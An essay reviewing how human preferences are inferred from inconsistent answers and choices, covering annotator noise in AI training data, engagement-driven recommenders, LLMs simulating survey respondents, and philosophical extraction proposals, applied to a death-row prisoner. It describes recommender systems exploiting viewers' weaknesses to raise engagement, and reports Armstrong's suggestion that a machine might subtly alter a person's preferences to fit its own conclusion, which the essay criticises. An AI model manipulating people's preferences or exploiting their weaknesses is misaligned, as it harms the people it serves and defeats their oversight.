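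People might answer consistently without holding a firm view. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic. When participants turned the page, a hidden strip of paper came away, reversing the meaning of two statements but leaving the ratings in place. Asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

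These people may still have had moral opinions. A rating in your own handwriting is good evidence of what you think, and few people expect a survey's questions to change. Some participants may have assumed they had misread the statement and gone along with it out of politeness. But they could still argue fluently for a position they hadn't taken, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a preference is the speaker's own. This is a problem for Blume's proposal that courts ask volunteers why they want to die. A prisoner who has signed a motion to drop his appeals has a written record of his choice in front of him, and he may be able to explain it convincingly whatever led him to sign.

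## AI systems trained on people's answers and behaviour

The Swedish researchers had planted the reversed statements themselves, so they could tell when people were defending opinions they didn't hold. Developers who train AI systems on people's judgements rarely have a check like that. They usually ask an annotator to judge a response once, and the reward model learns from that answer. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these answers may not express a preference at all.

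The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Someone with a *constructed preference* does have relevant views, but forms a judgement on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording could produce a different judgement.

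### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Both scales run to 100. They counted an inconsistency whenever one person's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

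Both figures probably overstate the problem. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies, so some of the others may have deserved different scores. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs one request is worse than the other. Scoring a story about children injuring a cat over several days 20 points above a story about children teasing one isn't inconsistent. On the three pairs that differ only in wording, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

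Some of the inconsistent scores are hard to explain. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another saw two requests for ways to increase a nuclear reactor's power while disabling its safety systems, and scored one 100 for harmfulness and the other 0.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four looked like mistakes, such as a middling score for a chatbot that had only repeated the prompt, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These labels depend on the researchers' judgement of whether a reply gave anyone a reason to like or dislike it. Nobody asked the annotators, who might have found a cheerful greeting pleasant the first time and irritating the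 third.

### Removing the inconsistent half

The paper's most striking claim is that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts, or nearly one in five. For this result Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator

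$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of their scores within a theme}}{\text{variance expected for a random set of their scores}}.$$

A value well below 1 means that the annotator scores prompts on the same theme more alike than randomly chosen prompts. The researchers then split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew groups of five, and checked whether a majority of each group scored a prompt above 50. The more consistent half gave scores 13 points higher on average.

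So the procedure removed half of the annotators, rather than a few unreliable ones. The counts in the appendix are also hard to reconcile with the headline figure. Compared with using all the annotators, the majority judgement changed for 17 prompts when only the consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the inconsistent half did. These add up to 28, which is 18.6% of about 150. If the dataset has about 150 prompts and the headline figure adds the two counts, removing the inconsistent half changed about 11% of the judgements.

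It's also doubtful that the measure picks out people without real preferences. Suppose two annotators score four prompts about self-harm, ranging from a worried parent's question to a request for methods. One gives all four 90. The other gives 10, 30, 70 and 90, and so has a much higher variance within the theme, but a developer would probably want a system to draw those distinctions. The first annotator also has the higher average. Anyone who scores near the top of the scale has little room to vary, which could partly explain why consistent annotators seemed stricter. Dividing by each person's overall variance only partly corrects for this.

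Whatever the right percentage is, leaving out people who waver changes whose views the data represent. In PluriHarms, it would produce a stricter AI system. A pollster who discarded everyone whose answer about the death penalty had changed would learn only what people with settled views think. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether filtering annotators makes a reward model better.

Their cheaper suggestions are easier to accept. Repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the cost of annotation and lets developers measure how often annotators give the same answer twice, which most datasets don't show. They also recommend letting annotators say they are unsure. In the Reuters/Ipsos death penalty poll, 13% of people didn't take a side. If the poll had forced them to choose, a system trained on the answers would have treated those forced choices as preferences too.

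### Who gets the kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imagined patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children they had, how many years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 of these comparisons. By design, six of them came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would find them hard to recognise.

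Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. They deviated from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly divided.

The 20% instability on the least stable comparison is more than half what coin-tossing would produce. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would still have a "usual" answer, whichever side came up more often. On average, they would depart from it about 34% of the time over six tosses and about 38% over ten.

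Keswani and colleagues argue that these reversals aren't just random noise, because they were more common when people found a comparison harder and when they weighed more of the facts. But random noise would also produce more reversals on hard comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person often switches between two options that have nearly equal utility for them, even if those utilities never change.

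Better evidence of real change comes from models that the researchers fitted separately to each person's answers in each session. If somebody's way of deciding stays the same, the models should make similar predictions however far apart the sessions are. Agreement did fall as the gap grew, though only slightly, with a correlation of −0.12. (Two weeks is a short time for moral views to change, and these were laypeople making imaginary decisions.)

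The researchers then divided people into four groups by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. A neural network trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because if a person gives their usual answer to a comparison only 80% of the time, even a system that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time. For the least stable group, errors also tended to increase with time since training, which suggests that the system had learned views that some people later changed.

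Even the steadiest people came to rely more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking a short cut, or they may have worked out, after a few hundred comparisons, what they cared about. A system that follows their latest answers would copy their fatigue in the first case and be correct in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't reveal why people changed, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. Reasons would help, although the Swedish participants fluently explained opinions that weren't theirs.

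### What people watch

Recommendation systems avoid the trouble with people's answers by observing their behaviour instead. Netflix began with answers, using customers' DVD ratings in the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve its recommendations. According to Gorman and Armstrong's *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), Netflix later found behaviour more useful for its business, and based its recommendations first on customers' engagement and eventually on whether they stayed.

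A measure can be more useful to Netflix without being more accurate about what customers want. A customer who keeps paying has had time to judge the service as a whole, so retention is probably better evidence than a single evening's viewing. But, as with any default, people also stay subscribed by doing nothing.

Gorman and Armstrong built a simple simulation to show how watching and wanting can diverge. Each day a system picks one of 1,000 videos for a viewer. Some features of a video matter to the viewer's preferences, such as its genre and characters. Others work on the viewer's weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. Let $\Delta_R$ be the distance between the video and what the viewer wants, and $\Delta_p$ the distance between the video's tricks and those the viewer is most susceptible to. The chance that the viewer watches to the end is

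$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2},$$

and the value of watching is $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$, where 0 is the value of doing something else.

Suppose one video has $\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.8$. The viewer has a 43% chance of finishing it, and it is worth 5 to them. A second video has $\Delta_R^2 = 0.2$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.1$. The viewer has a 74% chance of finishing it, but it is worth −10 to them. A system designed to maximise the chance that people finish videos will pick the second, and an observer who assumes people prefer what they watch will call that a success.

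In the simulation, a system that knew everything about its viewers got them to finish 77% of its videos and left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average value of −2.4. A system that simply picked the video the viewer would most prefer had only 46% finished, but its average value was about +3. The researchers chose the scale, so these numbers don't estimate the harm that any real service does. They do show that better predictions needn't help the viewer. A system that started out knowing only viewers' preferences served them worse as it learned their weaknesses. (The simulation also keeps preferences fixed, whereas real recommendations may change what people want.)

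Real clicks can mislead too. Gorman and Armstrong describe an experiment in which researchers compared clicks with people's ratings and found that some clicks came from users who couldn't find the information they wanted. A system trained to increase clicks would have made that information harder to find.

Smitha Milli and colleagues made a similar comparison on Twitter, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They asked users about the tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking selected for them and about the tweets they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured angry tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users didn't prefer the political tweets the ranking selected. When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they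 wanted, hostility fell, but users may have seen more of what they already agreed with.

The audit shows that users' answers and their clicks give different results for political tweets, but someone still has to decide which method is wrong about what users want. For many users, the answers may show what they want and the clicks only their weaknesses. But enjoying attacks on one's opponents is awkward to admit to a researcher, much as favouring executions seems to be awkward to admit on the telephone, so some users' answers may be misleading.

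### A language model as a respondent

Researchers can ask a language model what people would choose instead of collecting more answers or clicks. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, using pairs of short life stories that each described a fictional person's family, work, hobbies, income and death. They varied several details at random, including income and age at death (60 to 90). They asked Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves, and analysed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the US adult population.

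They then told GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, that it was an adult American and gave it the same pairs. The model answered immediately in one version and reasoned first in another. The percentages of matching answers below are approximate conversions from the correlations the researchers report.

| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
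| Matches a randomly chosen person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Gives the same answer when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Value of a longer life, in income | baseline | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Value attached to the sentence about hardship at work | baseline | 32% lower | 75% higher |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is partly because people's answers are so noisy. Suppose that on each occasion a person states their preference with probability $1 - \nu$ and otherwise answers at random. The correlation between their answers on two occasions is then $(1 - \nu)^2$. The researchers repeated one pair for each returning respondent about four weeks later and found a correlation of 0.489, so $\nu$ is about 0.30. In other words, people answered as if they were guessing 30% of the time. (This counts anybody who really changed their mind within the four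 weeks as guessing.)

People also want different things. The researchers estimate that, without the noise, an average of 80% of people would prefer one of the two lives and 20% the other. Even a perfect guess about the majority would therefore be wrong for one person in five. Write $\lambda$ for how often the model identifies the majority's preference, with a random guess otherwise. For immediate answers, the correlation between the model and a person was 0.326, and

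$$0.326 = \lambda \times \sqrt{0.489} \times \sqrt{0.832} \times (1 - 2 \times 0.204).$$

The two square roots allow for noise in people's answers and in the model's, and the last factor allows for the minority. Solving gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.86, or about 0.92 with reasoning. Both estimates have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the model may be close to perfect at this or noticeably worse than the estimates suggest.

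The match was less close for amounts. Reasoning improved the model's predictions of which life people would choose but made its valuations less accurate, and its value for a longer life was more than double the human figure. Other OpenAI models' values for a longer life ranged from 72% below the human figure to 42% above it. GPT-4o, an older model, came within about 5%. Without human answers, a researcher could not have known which model was most accurate.

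### What a match would show

Abdel Haq and colleagues questioned the model before the human results were published, so it can't have been repeating them. It must have learned something about how Americans compare lives from the human writing it was trained on, and that knowledge could help researchers design surveys or study people they can't interview.

The model seems to have learned much less about individuals. The researchers gave it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then added the respondent's answers to eight questions about topics such as money, work and longevity. Neither step meaningfully improved its predictions. A model like this might correctly predict that most condemned prisoners would rather live, but wrongly predict the same of Scott Dozier.

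A match between the model and the survey also can't show that people's answers were right. Abdel Haq and colleagues recognise that the model may have copied people's biases along with their preferences. If people underrate how much they would mind a stressful job, and the novels and online discussions that the model learned from reflect this, the model's answers will match the survey's because both contain the same mistake.

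Researchers have also used language models to stand in for respondents to political surveys. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey participants and found that its answers reproduced many patterns in how Americans vote. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues put questions from Pew's surveys to several models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) and found large differences between the models' answers and those of the American public. The differences persisted when they asked a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Both teams used models that are now several generations old.

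The death penalty would be a poor subject for such a test, because a model could reproduce published polls from its training data. Abdel Haq and colleagues avoided political opinions partly for this reason. Pew's latest figure also differs from Gallup's by 17 points, so whether a simulated poll succeeded would depend on which pollster the researcher chose as the standard.

### Repeatability, agreement and validity

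Ghafouri et al. and Keswani et al. test whether people give the same answer when asked the same question again. Failing this test is more informative than passing it. If someone scores the same greeting 10 and then 100, at least one of the scores is a poor guide to what they think of it. But an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "kind" will answer consistently, even if the developer meant something else by "helpful".

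The Twitter audit tests whether what people do agrees with what they say. Netflix's change of method does not test this, because the company judged the methods by its own results. Abdel Haq and colleagues test repeatability by questioning people again after four weeks, and agreement by comparing people with GPT-5.4. Agreement with the model is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate measurements, because the model learned from what people write. The studies of simulated respondents have the same limitation.

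Only Gorman and Armstrong could test validity directly, because they decided in advance what their simulated viewers wanted and could check each system against it. No such record exists of what real viewers, annotators or prisoners want.

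## What would make an extraction procedure reasonable

Nobody has a record of what real people want, so the designers of an extraction procedure have to defend it by how it treats the evidence rather than by checking its answers. The main proposals disagree most about how to treat conflicting evidence.

Two people are enough to compare them. One is a citizen who, like many of Hood's respondents in Malaysia, says that the law should require a death sentence for every murder, and then chooses prison for eight of the ten murderers an interviewer describes to her. A government that wants to follow public opinion must decide how to interpret her answers. The other is a prisoner who dropped his appeals in March while in solitary confinement, resumed them in June while in an ordinary cell, and dropped them again in October when he was back in solitary. A court must decide whether to let his execution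 go ahead.

### Counting only choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rely on behaviour as much as they can. Under their rule, A is better than B for a person if the person never chooses B when A is available. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* recommends this approach because it avoids assumptions about people's objectives that may be impossible to verify. When choices conflict, the rule gives no ranking, and Bernheim and Rangel would "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

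The rule never produces a circular ranking, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. A person offered all three has to take one, but whichever they take, an option ranked above it was also available, so the three rankings can't all hold. The rule can still leave some pairs unranked. Someone might choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and then take A when offered all three. The rule ranks A above B and B above C, but it doesn't rank A against C, because each has been chosen when the other was available.

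It gives no ranking for the prisoner, because he has chosen dropping when he could have continued and continuing when he could have dropped. A single exception to someone's usual choice is enough to prevent a ranking. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney experiment, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If everyone did so at the same rate, independently on each occasion, six repetitions of a comparison would produce a ranking for about 69% of people at the 6% rate ($0.94^6$) and 26% at the 20% rate ($0.8^6$).

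The result also depends on how the observer describes the options. To separate an option from the conditions under which it was chosen, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is still red if another person picks it, so colour is part of the option, while the moment when the person chose is only a condition of choosing. By this test, the cell in which the prisoner would wait for his appeal is part of the option, because he would have to live in it whoever decided, but the cell in which he signed the motion is only a condition of his choice.

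If he was choosing between execution and a wait in solitary, his choices are consistent. He ranks a wait in an ordinary cell above execution, and execution above a wait in solitary. If solitary only affected his state of mind as he signed, the choices conflict. An observer could find out which is true by asking him, in each cell, what he would want if his wait were in solitary and what he would want if it were in an ordinary cell. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a similar experiment with snacks by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. Workers chose a snack to receive at a particular time of day a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, picked more Mars bars and fewer apples, even when the delivery time was the same.

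The rule applies to choices with consequences, and the citizen only gave answers, so strictly it doesn't apply to her. If we treat her answers as choices of a sentence for each murderer, the rule gives a more useful result than it did for the prisoner. She gave two of the ten murderers death in both parts of the interview, so the rule ranks death above prison for those two and gives no ranking for the other eight. A government could learn from this that she opposes complete abolition, but it would learn nothing that helps it decide whether to let judges choose the sentence.

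Bernheim and Rangel would narrow the gaps by deleting choices in which the person misunderstood the options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. Stepping out does not show that these visitors want to be hit by a car. An observer could likewise delete the choice of a prisoner who dropped his appeals after misreading a letter from the court.

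Their treatment of illness is more unusual. Suppose a man's anxiety attacks make him miserable and stop him thinking clearly. Bernheim and Rangel would try to predict what he would choose if he felt just as bad but could think clearly. They wouldn't substitute a calm person's choice, because his misery is real. A court that applied this to a depressed prisoner would take his present suffering into account but disregard a false belief that it will never end. The two would be hard to separate in practice, since hopelessness is part of how depression feels.

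Bernheim and Rangel think that a person's instructions about which of his choices to count can't resolve a conflict between those choices. Suppose the prisoner writes in June, "Ignore anything I ask for from solitary." That instruction is itself a choice made in an ordinary cell, and the dispute is about whether his choices in an ordinary cell should outrank his choices in solitary. A further choice about whether to obey the instruction would raise the same problem. Bernheim and Rangel also doubt that going by the majority of his choices would help. He has dropped his appeals twice and continued them once, but he may think best in the rarer condition.

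### Removing mistakes

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule "rather unhelpful" and point out that deleting suspect choices brings it close to a more ambitious approach, which they call *preference purification*, a term they take from Hausman. People who use this approach treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what someone would have chosen without those mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, compare people's decisions with those they would have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

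Han Bleichrodt and colleagues worked out a version for doctors. A patient is unconscious, and the doctor has only the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers to questions about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model that allows for the patient misjudging probabilities and minding losses more than equal gains, then removes both distortions and follows the preferences that remain.

Suppose the prisoner is like the earlier pessimist, who values the wait at −1 and a life sentence at 10 but acts as if his chances were half what they are. If the true chance is 12%, he values appealing at $-1 + 0.06 \times 10 = -0.4$, so he drops the appeal. With the correct probability, its value is $-1 + 0.12 \times 10 = 0.2$, so the purifier would continue the appeal on his behalf. But if he is actually the accurate prisoner who finds the wait twice as bad, the purifier has mistaken one of his wants for an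 error and removed it.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Price ranks the tariffs independently of anyone's psychology. Most inconsistent choices can't be checked against a standard like this. In one experiment, students who were given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Sellers think about losing a mug, while choosers think about gaining one. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong.

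Their main objection is that purification assumes a rational agent inside the person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise an ordinary man called Joe. Joe's choice of dessert depends on which one is at the front of the counter. They see no reason to expect SuperReasoner to be different, because even if he can work out everything there is to know about cream cake, what he feels like eating may still depend on what catches his eye.

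The citizen is in a similar position. She thinks of the victims when asked about murder in general, but of the young man when she reads that he was provoked. To find her undistorted view, a purifier has to know how much attention each deserves. Part of her conflict may be a simple mistake, as with the energy tariffs. If she says, "I hadn't thought of cases like that," she has corrected her general answer herself. But if she had thought of them and still feels pulled both ways, there may be no error to remove.

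Thoma (2020) considers this critique powerful. Defenders of purification have an answer, though. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which roughly concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If purified preferences are defined by structural rationality, nobody needs to assume an inner agent who already holds them. (In *‘On the Econ within’*, also from 2016, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman himself doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.)

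This answers the psychological objection, but consistency is a weak requirement. The citizen's attitudes would be consistent if she stopped supporting the mandatory law, or if she decided that she had been too soft on the eight. A purifier needs some further reason to pick one over the other.

### Asking a better-informed self

Theories of informed preference offer such a reason by giving authority to what the person would want if they knew more. The economist John Harsanyi wrote in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, when adding up people's preferences to make moral judgments. That would matter if the citizen enjoys the thought of a murderer's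 fear. But excluding her enjoyment is a decision about what should count in public policy, and it doesn't show what she wants.

The philosopher Peter Railton refined this idea in *Moral Realism* (1986) by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse, so a Lonnie who knew this would want his actual self to want clear fluids. The refinement is needed because the informed and actual versions of a person have different needs. A prisoner who knew everything would not need a lawyer's advice, but he would want his ignorant self to get some.

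Lonnie needs only one fact, but the prisoner would have to know what thirty years of a life sentence are like. David Sobel doubts that anybody could have all the knowledge such comparisons require. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argues that some lives can be understood only by experiencing them without the others in mind. A prisoner can't feel what it is like to serve a sentence without hope while also remembering being released. We could imagine him living each life in turn, forgetting it before he starts the next, and getting all his memories back at the end. Sobel sees little reason to trust the judgement the prisoner would then make.

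Another of Sobel's objections applies to the prisoner. A fully informed version of him might regard an ordinary human life as we regard life after severe brain damage, and conclude that his actual self would be better off dead. He would then advise the prisoner to drop the appeal, for a reason that would apply equally to people outside prison.

Connie Rosati asks in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) why the informed version of a person should have any authority. Learning that much would change a person's character as well as their beliefs. If the citizen attended a hundred murder trials and ten executions, she might become harder or gentler, possibly depending on which she saw first. She could reasonably ask what the views of the woman she would become have to do with her. The classroom experiments give this some support, since the opinions of Bohm's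 students shifted during his course and shifted back within a few years.

These objections are strongest against procedures that assume full information, and much weaker against those that add only a few relevant facts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a case of the second kind. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't help him. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this sense of wanting *volition*.

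His essay is about what a superintelligent machine should do for humanity. He proposes that it follow what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", where those wishes agree. He also describes ways a single person's volition can be hard to use.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about the box at once, so the distance is short. Yudkowsky also imagines that Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. A volition that leaves out the killing is more distant, because Fred would not agree to it today. A volition that leaves out the citizen's wish for revenge might be similarly distant, if she thinks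 revenge is no reason to punish.

*Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as in Yudkowsky's example of a person who wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. The prisoner may be muddled if an approaching execution date makes him want to fight and the prospect of more hearings makes him want to stop.

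When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky's machine "does not guess". It leaves the question open and calls a programmer, or shuts down. He also wants distant or uncertain volitions to count for more as warnings than as instructions. A prediction that someone would probably regret something later may be enough reason to hold off, but doing something irreversible because of such a prediction requires much better evidence. A court that followed this advice would postpone the prisoner's execution. But if he really can't bear solitary, the court would be leaving him there while it waited for his wishes to become clearer.

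Yudkowsky is far more cautious about people extrapolating each other's wishes. He thinks a helpful friend should go no further than the person would readily agree to, because people are bad at this kind of prediction and too fond of running other people's lives. He says "that settles it" if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees.

### Using the person's own standards

Yudkowsky wanted volition to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which gives meta-preferences a role in the procedure. Armstrong has tried to describe how this could work for one person. He starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons people make in their minds while keeping most other things fixed, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor". He openly assumes that these comparisons count as preferences. This lets him get around his own theorem about behaviour, because two people who act alike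 could make different comparisons.

An observer would collect partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that keep the person close to their normal state of mind, since long questions can create the preferences they are meant to find. The observer weights each partial preference by how strongly the person holds it, with less weight for situations far outside their experience. The observer extends the preferences to similar situations and, in the simplest version, adds them up. Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights.

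Suppose that the citizen's wish to see killers die for their crimes has a weight of 5. She also counts a killer's youth, provocation and any doubt about his guilt as reasons against execution, each with a weight of 3. When asked the general question, she thinks only of her wish to see killers die for their crimes, so she says that every murderer should die. In eight of the ten cases, at least two of the reasons against execution apply. Their combined weight is at least 6, which exceeds 5, so she chooses prison. In the other two cases at most one applies, so she chooses death. One set of weights explains all her answers, and it implies that she would be better served by a law that lets judges decide.

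Now suppose that one of those two murderers was provoked, and that she also wants anger to play less part in her views, so the observer halves the weight on retribution from 5 to 2.5. Provocation, at 3, now outweighs retribution, and only the murderer with nothing in his favour still gets death. If her meta-preference were instead never to let pity soften her, and the observer halved the weight of each reason against execution from 3 to 1.5, even all three together would add up to only 4.5, less than the 5 for retribution, and all ten murderers would get death.

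The prisoner is a harder case because his weights may change from month to month. Armstrong's method describes a person at a particular time, or on average over a short period. A very short period gives momentary urges too much influence, while a long one leaves more room for manipulation or drift. Turchin and Denkenberger report another of Armstrong's examples in *Literature Review*, a person who doesn't want to live beyond a hundred but will always want to live until next year. A prisoner could likewise dread growing old in prison but want every morning to live another day. Adding up the weights gives an answer, even though neither wish has to be a mistake.

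Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objects that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Dai would worry less if the method were applied to a careful moral philosopher, but most people aren't. Their different standards would lead them to different conclusions, which can't all be right if there are moral facts. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* makes the more practical objection that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them.

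Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences than to their meta-preferences. He said he was working on how to deal with meta-preferences that are confident but ignorant. He is aiming for an adequate result because he doubts there is a best one, and he thinks different people might even have different moral truths.

His reply would help a prisoner who believes that real men don't beg for their lives, because the prisoner's wish to live would count for more than his low opinion of that wish. But the same adjustment would give less weight to the citizen's wish to be less angry. Someone has to decide which of these standards is ignorant and which is wise, and they can't use the person's own standards to decide, because those are being judged.

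Armstrong also expects people to reject whatever the procedure concludes about them, just because it came from a machine. If the result were safe enough, he suggests, the machine might subtly change the person's preferences to match it. That would undermine the main reason for trusting the method, because a prisoner's agreement is evidence that the court has read him correctly only if nobody changed his preferences to get it.

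### Denying that there is anything to find

All of these proposals assume that there are real values behind the conflicting evidence. Turchin doubts this, arguing that human values are useful descriptions of behaviour and not real objects inside people. He compares counting a person's values to deciding whether a mountain with several summits is one mountain or three, which depends on how closely the observer looks. He also thinks values predict behaviour badly. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, about 10% of theology students who were late for a talk stopped to help a man in their path, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. Turchin and Denkenberger surveyed more than 20 writers on AI safety and found many competing theories of human values, which they take as a sign that the subject is hard to define.

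The evidence from behaviour against the existence of preferences is weaker than it looks. A student who hurries past someone in need may value both helping and being on time, and be upset afterwards. Competing theories of preference don't show much either, since people disagreed for centuries about what heat is, even though heat exists. Turchin grants that people's statements about their preferences exist, at least when they make them. His doubts are about a deeper level that is supposed to produce those statements.

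Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) gives more direct evidence that people sometimes construct preferences as they answer. It discusses a study that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers chose between two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher selling price on the riskier one.

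Slovic's explanation is that people use the part of the problem that suits the question. When they set a price in chips, they start from the 79 chips and adjust too little for the low chance of winning them. When they choose, the first bet's good odds attract them. Neither method reveals a ranking they already had. The citizen may be doing the same if she thinks about principles when asked about laws and about the man when asked about a man.

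Still, constructed preferences are not arbitrary. The same gamblers would all have taken a bet that was better in every respect. The prisoner would presumably have accepted a transfer out of solitary in March, June and October. Because those choices would not conflict, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank an ordinary cell above solitary. So his changes of mind do not show that he has no preferences, and he may have firm ones about everything except the question the court is asking.

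### Conditions that survive

None of the proposals gets from the evidence to a ranking without a decision that the evidence doesn't supply.

| Proposal | What somebody must decide first | Effect on the prisoner's result |
|---|---|---|
| Count only choices | Whether solitary is part of the option or only the place where he signed | A ranking that depends on his cell, or no ranking |
| Remove mistakes | Which of his choices were mistakes | Continue if they were the choices he made in solitary, drop if it was the one he made outside it |
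| Ask an informed self | What he learns, and in what order | Meeting prisoners who adapted to a life sentence might persuade him to live, and meeting others might not |
| Use his own standards | Whether an instruction he wrote in June outweighs his wish in October | Continue if it does, perhaps drop if it doesn't |

A reasonable procedure should therefore *declare its assumptions*. Hardly anyone disputes this. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state explicitly which choices they ignore and, where possible, to justify this by objective criteria. Armstrong calls his starting point an assumption. Even someone who thinks the prisoner constructs his preference when asked has to specify who should ask him and in which cell.

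The assumptions should also *lead to predictions that could turn out to be false*. If a court decides that solitary confinement distorted the prisoner's choice, it should expect him to resume his appeals after he is transferred out of it, and it should reconsider if he doesn't. Turchin and Denkenberger report that Kaj Sotala, another AI safety researcher, includes testability among his criteria for a theory of human values. Predictions based on an assumption can all come true even if the assumption is wrong about what the person wants, but requiring them stops an observer from explaining away whatever the prisoner does.

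*Separating beliefs from wants* has support from nearly every side. They agree that Fred should get the diamond, and that a prisoner who thinks guards are torturing him with a machine should not be executed to make it stop. They disagree about how far to go in correcting beliefs. Correcting Fred's belief about what is in a box doesn't change what he wants, but correcting a prisoner's belief that his life is worthless might, and the proposals differ on whether it does.

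Writers disagree about whether a procedure must be able to return no answer. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can do so, and Yudkowsky requires it whenever a volition is too chaotic. Armstrong wants the procedure to end with a complete utility function. He argues that a powerful machine without one is likely to drift until it has one, so it is better to start with one that is adequate. That argument applies to machines that will run for a long time and change themselves. A court deciding about one prisoner doesn't face that risk, and "we can't tell" seems better for a court than a ranking that depends on which month it looked at.

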